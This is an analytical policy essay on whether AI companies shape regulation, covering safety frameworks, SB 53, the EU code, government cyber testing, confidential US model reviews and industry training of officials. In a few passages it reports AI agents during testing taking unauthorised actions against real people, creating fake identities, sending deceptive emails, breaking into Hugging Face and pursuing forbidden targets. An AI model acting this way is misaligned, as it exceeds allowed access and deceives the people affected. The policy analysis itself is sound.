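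*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) calls the promises in these frameworks "if-then commitments". For example, a company might set the danger point at the ability to help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. It tests each new model for that ability. If a model has it, the company promises to secure the model against theft and set up blocks on dangerous requests before release. The company chooses the danger point, the test and the safeguards.

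The frameworks covered fewer harms than the White House list. Anthropic's covered catastrophic misuse and AI that acts on its own. OpenAI's first version covered weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, but in 2025 the company removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks. None of the frameworks had a threshold for discrimination.

Governments repeated their own list of threats from one document to the next. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined the most worrying models by three abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. On the same day the G7 countries published a code of conduct that closely followed the White House list. The preamble to the EU's AI Act repeats much of the G7 wording, including the phrase "barriers to entry" for weapons development and the reference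 to models "self-replicating". It also keeps bias and discrimination on its list of risks.

Governments adopted the companies' method at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". They also promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or release a model. Each company could choose which risks to cover. In a separate statement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as risks.

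The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopted this method. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Makers of the most capable models must assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; "cyber offence"; "loss of control"; and "harmful manipulation". Each company writes its own framework and sets its own risk levels, and the AI Office can challenge them.

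California's SB 53, signed that September, made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

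### What happened to discrimination, jobs and concentrated power

The definition in SB 53 excludes many large harms. For example, if a flaw in hiring software cost 100,000 people $20,000 each in lost wages, the $2 billion loss would fall outside the definition because it would be spread over thousands of separate decisions, none involving a weapon, a crime or a loss of control. The table shows how the other texts treat harms like this.

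| Text | Discrimination | Jobs | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | On the list of things to test for | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| First frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2023–24 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Only a promise of research on "societal risks" | Same promise | Same promise |
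| EU code, July 2025 | An example of a further risk to consider | Only through a mention of economic security | An example of a further risk to consider |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Outside | Outside |

Discrimination came closest to staying on the EU code's main list of dangers. The first draft, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination, but the final version does not. Birhane and colleagues say the drafters, with industry taking part, weakened the text at each stage until protections for human rights were optional. That slightly overstates the change, because companies must still look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But each company makes the initial judgement about whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count, a choice it does not have with cyberattacks.

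These texts are only part of the law, and some places have separate rules on discrimination. The AI Act has separate rules for AI used in hiring, and California's regulations against discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect two days after the governor signed SB 53. But none of these texts requires a developer to assess whether its model would give too much control to a few people or companies, including the developer itself.

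### Did the companies cause this?

Influence from the companies is one explanation, but researchers had described the same threats years earlier. In 2018 a group from universities, non-profits and OpenAI published a report on malicious uses of AI, including automated hacking. Philosophers and computer scientists had worried about losing control of intelligent machines for much longer. In May 2023 Google DeepMind researchers and colleagues from universities, non-profits and rival companies proposed testing models for extreme risks. The companies' method also has a partly official origin, because Anthropic modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

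A shared origin makes company influence hard to isolate but doesn't rule it out, since the companies employed some of these researchers and funded others. An official who worried about AI-designed pathogens in 2024 could have got the idea from a company, a university or a government biologist, and all three might have read the same papers.

Officials also made choices of their own. Before the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic, but nothing in it shows that Anthropic asked for the change. The change could be a sign of industry capture, but ministers may equally have wanted good relations with a new American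 administration that disliked work on bias.

The threats also turned out to be real, at least for hacking and loss of control. In July 2026, during AISI's own cyber tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month, OpenAI set traps to see whether its models would do something similar. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while the newer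 GPT-6 Astra never did.

These incidents happened after officials wrote the rules in 2024 and 2025, so they can't have been the reason for the rules. They do suggest that officials were right to take the threats seriously, whoever first persuaded them to. They don't show whether discrimination or concentrated power deserved less attention.

By the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for alleging capture, the case that companies captured the choice of threats is weak, because governments, researchers and companies reached similar lists at about the same time. The case is stronger for the method, in which companies write their own thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing this when the Seoul commitments extended the practice to other developers, and European and Californian rules later relied on it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would put into law practices that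 it and other leading developers already followed. Regulators could have written the thresholds themselves, as they do for pollutants in drinking water, but they might have done it badly, since few of them understood the models well enough.

### Does talk of safety protect the companies or burden their rivals?

Critics of this approach make two opposite complaints. One, from Yew and Judge, is that it can shield companies from tougher rules. In their account, companies first describe their tests as rigorous, so that voluntary frameworks seem sufficient, and then describe the science of testing as "nascent", so that binding rules seem premature. Governments and universities respond by funding more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's 2024 response to an earlier California bill, in which the company's chief executive called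 the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

The quotation shows that a company used this argument against a bill the governor later vetoed, but not that the argument was insincere. Tests of dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024, and a law that required a particular test could soon have been useless. Yew and Judge say that safety techniques may work as advertised and still help a company avoid regulation.

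Later events support part of their argument. Talk of an immature science didn't stop California and the EU from passing binding rules, but those rules leave a great deal to frameworks that the companies write, which is close to what the companies had offered. Yew and Judge also doubt that frameworks change much in practice, and they quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its policy would not "alter current uses of Claude". OpenAI's framework had a visible effect in 2026, when the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, though OpenAI itself then decided that the safeguards were good enough.

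Some proposals explicitly offer AI companies legal protection in exchange for safety oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that government should authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. No one could sue a certified developer for damages when a customer misused its model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would cover only the kinds of harm that the certification checked, so civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply unless the certification also covered harms such as bias.

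Safety has not crowded out other concerns altogether, since legislators are still passing laws about them. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), American states enacted almost 150 AI laws from more than 1,200 bills introduced in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decisions as well as rogue AI. Individual bills on other concerns can still lose out. Two weeks after signing SB 53, an AI safety law, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required human involvement when employers use software to discipline or dismiss workers. He might have vetoed it anyway, because employers opposed it.

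The other complaint is that safety rules burden the leading companies' rivals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the old "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell illegally while the shops were shut. Sincere AI safety advocates are the Baptists, and a large developer that wants fewer competitors would be the bootlegger.

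*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025) makes a similar argument at greater length. Metcalf accepts that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety rules, but warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and finds fault with several proposed remedies. This argument is a reason to design rules carefully, but it isn't evidence that companies have captured any particular rule.

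The complaint is plausible because compliance can take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose that writing a framework and running the tests costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, and 10% for one with $50 million. SB 53 largely avoids this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $5 million would be less than 1%. The EU code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways.

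A rule could protect the leaders and burden their rivals if it were cheap for companies that already had a framework and expensive for everyone else. The leaders' lobbying is a better guide than this theory. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that in mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly asked the US government to create "an equal playing field" by covering all highly capable models, including open, downloadable ones. That would have put new burdens on competitors, though there is also a good safety argument for it, because nobody can recall an open model. The companies don't seem to have got what they asked for.

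### Who designs the official tests?

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, designed its latest cyber test itself but used a company's scale to interpret the result. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built after consulting the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. Zero Energy had stronger security than an earlier network, which was small and weakly defended, and it had no planted weaknesses. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that Zero Energy's security design had been reviewed.

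Both Astra models broke into the network in every run they completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than 5%, so the real rate is probably higher than that. These attempts give much less information about how the model would do on other networks.

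The conditions also helped the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The NCSC still responded to the result at once by telling organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

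AISI concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy is closer to the second criterion, because it was one simulated network rather than many real systems.

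OpenAI had reached its own conclusion three months earlier, from different evidence. Its staff and outside experts had watched GPT-6 Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, was more cautious. It found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". These results may be consistent, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Whether a model is "Critical" therefore depends partly on how well protected a target must be to count as "hardened", a term OpenAI chose.

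It is useful for a government to check a company's rating with a test the company didn't design. AISI could have found that OpenAI was wrong, and a "Critical" rating would have required OpenAI to spend time and money on stronger safeguards. But if officials always report results on a company's scale, they may stop asking whether the scale has the right levels. A model just below "Critical" might still be able to shut down a poorly defended hospital.

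Testing software can also pass from government to industry. AI companies now use Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI released in May 2024. A user supplies a set of tasks, a way for the model to attempt them and a way to score the answers, and Inspect runs the test and records the results. Using the same software makes results easier to compare and repeat. But the user still chooses what to test, which could be discrimination, hacking ability or arithmetic, so an official who sees a company's results in Inspect's format shouldn't assume that AISI chose the questions.

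Singapore gives companies a formal role in its testing tools. Its government launched AI Verify, a toolkit for checking AI systems, as a pilot in 2022. The following year it set up the AI Verify Foundation, whose leading members included Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce. They help set the toolkit's direction alongside a government agency. Fairness is one of the toolkit's 11 principles and one of the few that the software tests directly, which suggests that company involvement does not always push discrimination out of testing.

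There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Singapore's officials had chosen the principles before the foundation existed, so the companies joined a project that already covered fairness. AI Verify also doesn't set a pass mark, which gives companies less reason to object to it. A bank could learn that its lending model approves 70% of men and 60% of women with similar finances, and then decide for itself whether the 10-point gap is acceptable.

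### The confidential American arrangements

The United States has the least visible system. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare) reports that President Trump issued an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, followed four days later by a national security memorandum. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than wider AI safety concerns. The order directed officials to write a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the government may classify the tests used to make that decision.

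On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Nolan pieced together its main terms from people who knew about the process and from other news reports:

- A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product.
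- Officials from several agencies carry out the review.
- The government holds the model in a secure setting and keeps detailed records of who uses it. The company's own staff may have only limited access during the review.
- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term.
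- Open models seem to fall outside it, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

Some of these terms don't look like the industry's work. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for open models to be covered, and no company would want to lose the use of its best model for a month. But only a handful of companies took part, and smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Since people on both sides of the regulation debate object to the secrecy, it is probably a problem in itself. Outsiders can't check whether the thresholds came from the NSA, the testing centre or a company's framework.

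An earlier dispute shows the risk of officials having no scale of their own for judging how serious a safety flaw is. In June Amazon warned the government that people could jailbreak one of Anthropic's models, or get around its safeguards. The government then imposed export controls on Anthropic. Government and industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* that a common standard might have prevented the controls.

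OpenAI has since said that it is working with "industry partners" on a common rating system for jailbreaks. It would be useful to have one soon, and the companies know more about jailbreaks than almost anyone. But if officials adopt the companies' system because nothing else exists, the companies will have helped decide which failures are serious enough for the government to act on. This would be a much clearer case of borrowing than the list of threats. AISI or the American testing centre could still prevent it by writing a rating system first.

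Other parts of the US government leave the choice of test to companies. In December 2026, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors would judge companies' control of AI. The guidance "does not require the use of any particular technology, testing method" or record-keeping procedure, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). Prosecutors will still consider whether a company's leaders seem to understand the risks. To judge that, prosecutors need some idea of what good testing looks like, which they could get from an AI company's course.

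### Can anyone trace a rule to a course or a secondee?

Birhane et al., Wei et al. and Tran et al. all studied how industry might influence AI policy, but none traced a particular rule or test to a particular course or secondee. Even when officials visibly consider an argument, they may not change the rule. Tran et al. cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court.

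A convincing study would need dated drafts of a rule or test and a record of who worked on each. Researchers could then see, for example, whether a harm disappeared from a draft soon after a secondee joined the team, and whether anyone else had asked for the change. The EU code comes closest to allowing this, because the AI Office published its drafts and discrimination's place in them changed. But the drafts don't show who asked for that change, and the American framework has no public drafts.

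## Would regulators be better off without company training?

An agency that refused all training from AI companies would avoid one source of influence, but its officials might miss problems that the training would have taught them to find. Whether refusing is wise depends on how much knowledge they would lose and whether someone else could teach them the same things.

### The case for company courses, and the replies

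The best argument for company courses is that the companies know more. Their engineers have trained frontier models, watched safeguards fail and fixed them. A professor can explain how a safeguard works, but has probably not seen thousands of real attempts to get around one. But the company decides which of its experience to share, and an official who sees only selected results can end up more wrong than before, even if every result is true.

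Companies can also explain a new model on the day they release it, while a government course takes months to prepare. The files for OPM's *2026 AI Training*, the US government's own set of modules, are dated August 2025, so they can't cover the break-ins by AI agents that came to light in July 2026. But much of what an overseer needs to know changes slowly. Working out whether a test measures what it is supposed to takes much the same skill from one model to the next. An agency could use company briefings to keep up with new developments and learn the basics elsewhere.

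Company courses are usually free, which matters to a small agency, but independent teaching isn't always expensive. Stanford University paid for 24 congressional staff to attend its first AI course in 2022. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA* lists the disclosed cost as $51,349, or about $2,140 each. At that price, the US testing centre could send 40 people for about $86,000, less than 1% of its annual budget, though the disclosed figure probably leaves out most of the cost of teaching.

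Defenders of company training can also point to the damage done by regulators who don't understand what they regulate. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff reviewed 32 of the published audits and found one problem. When the state comptroller's auditors checked the city's enforcement, they found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32 audits.

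It isn't clear that a course from a software company would have fixed this. The city's staff had not used their own department's enforcement workbook, so better management might have helped as much as better training. The final law also had a loophole that no inspector could close. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, it covered only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers had wide discretion to judge whether theirs did. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found bias audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of them reportedly use such tools. Better-informed legislators might have seen the loophole, but the original proposal was broader, so ignorance of the technology probably doesn't explain the whole problem.

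### How a course can help and still leave blind spots

Suppose the AI systems an official reviews contain 100 serious defects, and without training the official catches 20% of each kind. After a company course, the official catches 60% of defects of the kinds the course covered, but only 10% of the rest, because the official now spends less time looking for them.

| Defects caught, out of 100 | Course covers half of all defects | Course covers a fifth |
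|---|---|---|
| Kinds the course covered | 30 of 50 | 12 of 20 |
| All other kinds | 5 of 50 | 8 of 80 |
| Total after the course | 35 | 20 |
| Total without the course | 20 | 20 |

If the course covers a share *c* of the defects, the trained official catches

60*c* + 10(1 − *c*) = 10 + 50*c*

of the 100. This is more than 20 only if the course covers more than a fifth of them.

The broader course improves oversight overall, since the official catches 15 more defects. However, the trained official catches only five of the 50 defects that the course left out, while an untrained one would have caught ten. With the narrower course, the official catches the same total as an untrained one, so an agency that only counted findings would think nothing had changed. But the official now misses 72 of the 80 defects that the company chose to leave out of the course, up from 64.

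Counting defects also treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose the course covers half of them, but each defect it leaves out does four times as much damage as each one it covers. The covered half then causes only a fifth of the total damage. The trained official catches 35 defects and the untrained one catches 20, but the 35 account for no more of the damage. This could happen without the company planning it, if its engineers teach what they work on and nobody there is working on the worst problem.

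The harm comes entirely from the shift in attention. If the official still caught 20% of the other defects, any course would help, however narrow. Nobody seems to have measured how much AI courses narrow officials' attention, so the fall from 20% to 10% is an assumption. The low starting point is at least plausible, since New York City's staff found at most about 6% as many problems as the state auditors did.

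### Could officials demand the information instead?

Much of what companies teach officials is also available elsewhere. Universities can explain how language models work, and anyone with a subscription can practise using one. But only the developer has its training records, its internal test results and its logs of how customers have misused its products. It also employs the people who know which test results are unreliable.

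In the EU, officials can now demand much of the written material. The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the law's text, which lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model for the documents the AI Act requires it to keep and any other information needed to check compliance. The request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million. A company normally faces no such fine for leaving something out of a free course.

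The EU AI Office's experience suggests that legal power gets regulators information that companies don't share voluntarily. In the year before its powers took effect, the office received information from developers and held technical talks with them, according to the European Commission. But *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including a summary of training data that the EU AI Act already required.

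The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into outside systems during testing. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The public does not yet know how complete the companies' answers were.

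Legal demands also have limits. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. And a request has to specify what information the Commission wants, so officials can't ask for the results of a kind of test they don't know exists. They therefore need some training first, although the company doesn't have to provide it.

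Documents can also be hard to interpret without the engineers who wrote them. The Act lets the AI Office hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it sends a request. Officials could use this to learn much of what a good company course would teach them, but they would ask the questions and could follow up with a formal demand. They may also hear from insiders without the company's permission. The AI Office has launched a tool that lets people who work with AI developers securely report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

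The British and American testing bodies still depend on companies' consent, though that could change in the United States. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, describes a Senate bill from September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Until Congress passes such a law, American testers would lose more than the AI Office would by refusing to learn from companies.

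### Who else could teach officials?

The main alternatives differ in what they cost, what they can teach, how many people they reach and how much they depend on AI companies.

| Source of expertise | Cost to the agency | What it offers | Reach | Independence from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company courses | Usually nothing | Detailed knowledge of the company's own products | Potentially millions | None |
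| OPM's modules | Nothing to download | The basics of AI and its responsible use | Anyone with suitable software | Government-issued, but the authors are unnamed |
| Stanford's courses | Often nothing, or travel | Academic teaching on technology, law and policy | About 30 aides a year in person, thousands online | Companies help to fund the institute |
| Horizon fellows | Little, since Horizon pays them | A full-time adviser with technical knowledge | More than 150 people in three years, across all its programmes | Mostly foundation money, from donors with views on AI risk |
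| Specialists on staff | High salaries, every year | The ability to run tests and question companies | Dozens of people, who can advise many more | Government pays, though some will have worked for the companies |

OPM's modules are the easiest to share, since any organisation can download them and run them on its own training software. They are meant to build "foundational knowledge" and focus on using AI responsibly in government, so they are a reasonable replacement for an AI company's introductory course but poor preparation for investigating the company.

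Governments also rely on universities to train officials. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI spent three years developing an online series with the General Services Administration and the White House budget office. The series covers technical foundations, uses in government and ways to reduce risk. More than 10,000 people had registered by January 2025, according to the institute's *Empowering Policymakers* (2025), though some may not have finished it.

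HAI's best-known course for officials is its annual boot camp for congressional staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions over three days in August, on subjects from chips and energy to education and national security. One is about making AI safe and reliable, and another is about governance. The governance speakers included Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who has criticised both the industry's power and its critics' focus on distant catastrophes, views that an aide is unlikely to hear in a ChatGPT webinar.

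Industry still has some influence on the boot camp. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, spoke at a dinner about "U.S.-led Innovation". The closing conversation featured John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who chairs the board of Google's parent company. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, also runs an AI company.

AI companies also give Stanford HAI money. Its brochure, *HAI Founding Members Program*, offers a three-year membership at $5 million a year, which lets the member direct $1.155 million of each year's fee towards research and other activities that match its priorities. The brochure quotes a senior Google scientist on the benefits to "participating Googlers". HAI's *Corporate Affiliate Program* also lists Google and IBM as members.

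None of this shows that companies paid for the boot camp. Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of a 2023 press article, reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation covered most of the cost that year. It also reports that Russell Wald, then HAI's policy director, said his division took no corporate money. Keeping corporate money out of his division helps, but HAI as a whole would still lose money if its corporate members left.

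The course is still very different from a trip run by the industry. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

The boot camp's larger weakness may be that it is small. It taught 24, 32 and 27 staff in its first three years, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford’s AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers*. Other universities also offer training. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reports that about 50 staff attended a session by Johns Hopkins experts, and that Princeton held sessions for staff of Congress and federal agencies.

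### Do foundations spread their own view of risk?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years. Participants first take ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works. Their 2026 salaries range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a recruitment notice from Rutgers. A 1970 law allows non-profits such as Horizon to pay people who work in government.

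Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the fellowship with a $2.9 million grant. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. Open Philanthropy has long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

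In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows worked for three senators who were leading work on AI legislation. Another senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Raji told Politico that the network's focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also feared it would lead to a licensing system that only the largest companies could handle. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and his foundation had given OpenAI $30 million.

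Later critics objected to the fellowships for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to fellows who had worked on limiting chip exports to China, which many people who worry about AI catastrophes support. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that public distrust of AI was "manufactured" and cited research tracing much of the money behind pro-regulation groups to a few donors, including Moskovitz. Critics therefore disagree about whether these donors are helping the leading AI companies or holding the industry back.

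Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied most fully in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and turns down donors who want to influence particular policies. He told Politico that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by the time of the Washington Examiner's article, which also reported that some fellows had published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from his Anthropic investment to philanthropy.

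A 2022 Open Philanthropy document weakens this defence a little. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

The reporting shows that fellows worked on subjects their funders cared about, but not that any office changed its position because of them. Offices choose their fellows, and one that wants an AI specialist is probably interested in AI already. But a free full-time aide is a much larger subsidy, in Hall and Deardorff's sense, than a company's briefing. If people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to apply, offices could do more work on catastrophes without Horizon screening anyone or giving any instructions. The coverage example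 therefore applies to foundations too, even though they have no product to protect.

### Paying for permanent experts

Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are "not a long-term solution", because government needs its own permanent experts. Hiring them is the most expensive option. Salaries for ten specialists at $300,000 each would use up 30% of the US testing centre's budget, although $3 million is very little for the federal government.

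The AI Office already has some experts. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of its staff worked on AI safety before the Office's powers took effect. That may be too few, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists and an adviser from Oxford can provide some of the missing expertise.

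Some specialists would come from AI companies and might bring those companies' assumptions with them, though Zwetsloot says some former employees are quite critical of them because of what they saw there. Permanent specialists could run tests that no company had chosen and teach colleagues which questions to ask.

An agency would still need to make sure its officials consulted its experts. New York City has an Office of Technology and Innovation, but the inspectors who found one problem in 32 audits never asked that office about possible violations.

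## Which safeguards limit a company's influence over the officials it trains?

An agency that accepts company courses can still try to limit the influence that comes with them. Hospitals, medical educators and health ministries have tried this with other industries, and some of their rules are much stricter than any that apply to AI companies. US federal gift rules cover AI companies but allow most of the training.

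### Gift rules

Federal employees may not accept gifts from a "prohibited source", such as a company that their agency regulates or buys from. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* includes "services as well as gifts of training" among gifts. An AI company therefore can't usually give one Federal Trade Commission lawyer a free place on a course for which it charges the public $400. The exception for small gifts is limited to $20 per occasion and $50 a year from any one company.

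But the definition leaves out anything "secured by the Government under Government contract", so training that an agency gets as part of a software deal isn't a gift. It also leaves out events that are free to the public or to all government employees, which covers many webinars. A $400 course could be a forbidden gift if the company offered it to one investigator but not if it came with the agency's licences, because the definition doesn't depend on what the course teaches.

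Employees can also attend a large event for free if their agency approves in writing. The event must bring together people with diverse views and let them exchange ideas. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* gives the example of a banquet for forty of a utility company's officials and their guests, which wouldn't qualify even if a consumer advocate came too. An AI company's private workshop for a regulator, taught only by the company's staff, probably wouldn't qualify either. Before approving an event, the agency may consider whether the government also gives access to people who disagree with the host. This is a sensible test for a company course, but it doesn't apply to training under a contract.

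The rules used to limit when employees could accept "vendor promotional training", to keep gifts consistent with a separate regulation on buying computer systems. That regulation ended in 1996, and the Office of Government Ethics' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* (2015) proposed removing the limit. The current rules no longer contain it.

Bringing back the old limit on vendor promotional training would do little about today's AI courses. An earlier edition of the rules, the Office of Government Ethics' *Exceptions*, defined this as training meant to promote a company's products or services. The definition excluded training "provided under a Government contract" and a contractor's lessons on using what the government had already bought. The limit could have applied to a free introductory course before a sale, but not to the courses that come with the current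 deals.

The rules that let agencies accept outside payment for officials' travel to meetings use a similar term. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What definitions apply to this chapter* (2011) excluded "promotional vendor training" from those meetings, so a company couldn't have used that rule to pay for officials' travel to a sales course.

The gift rules also do little to address gratitude. In 2015 the Office of Government Ethics proposed that employees consider whether a gift would make them "feel a sense of obligation to the donor". The current list of factors omits this, though employees may still consider it. An official who accepts a forbidden course has to pay the company the course's market value, which may remove the sense of debt but can't undo what the official learned.

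No study seems to have examined whether these rules make officials' decisions fairer. The rules cover only the executive branch, so congressional aides, federal judges and state officials are covered by other rules.

### Separating the money from the teaching

Most American doctors have to take accredited courses to keep their licences. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education, which accredits the organisations that run many of these courses, lets drug and device companies pay for a course but not control it. Under standards in effect since January 2022, the organiser must choose the content and teachers without any influence from the company, decide how to spend the money, and tell doctors where it came from. The company can't advertise in the teaching room within 30 minutes of the session.

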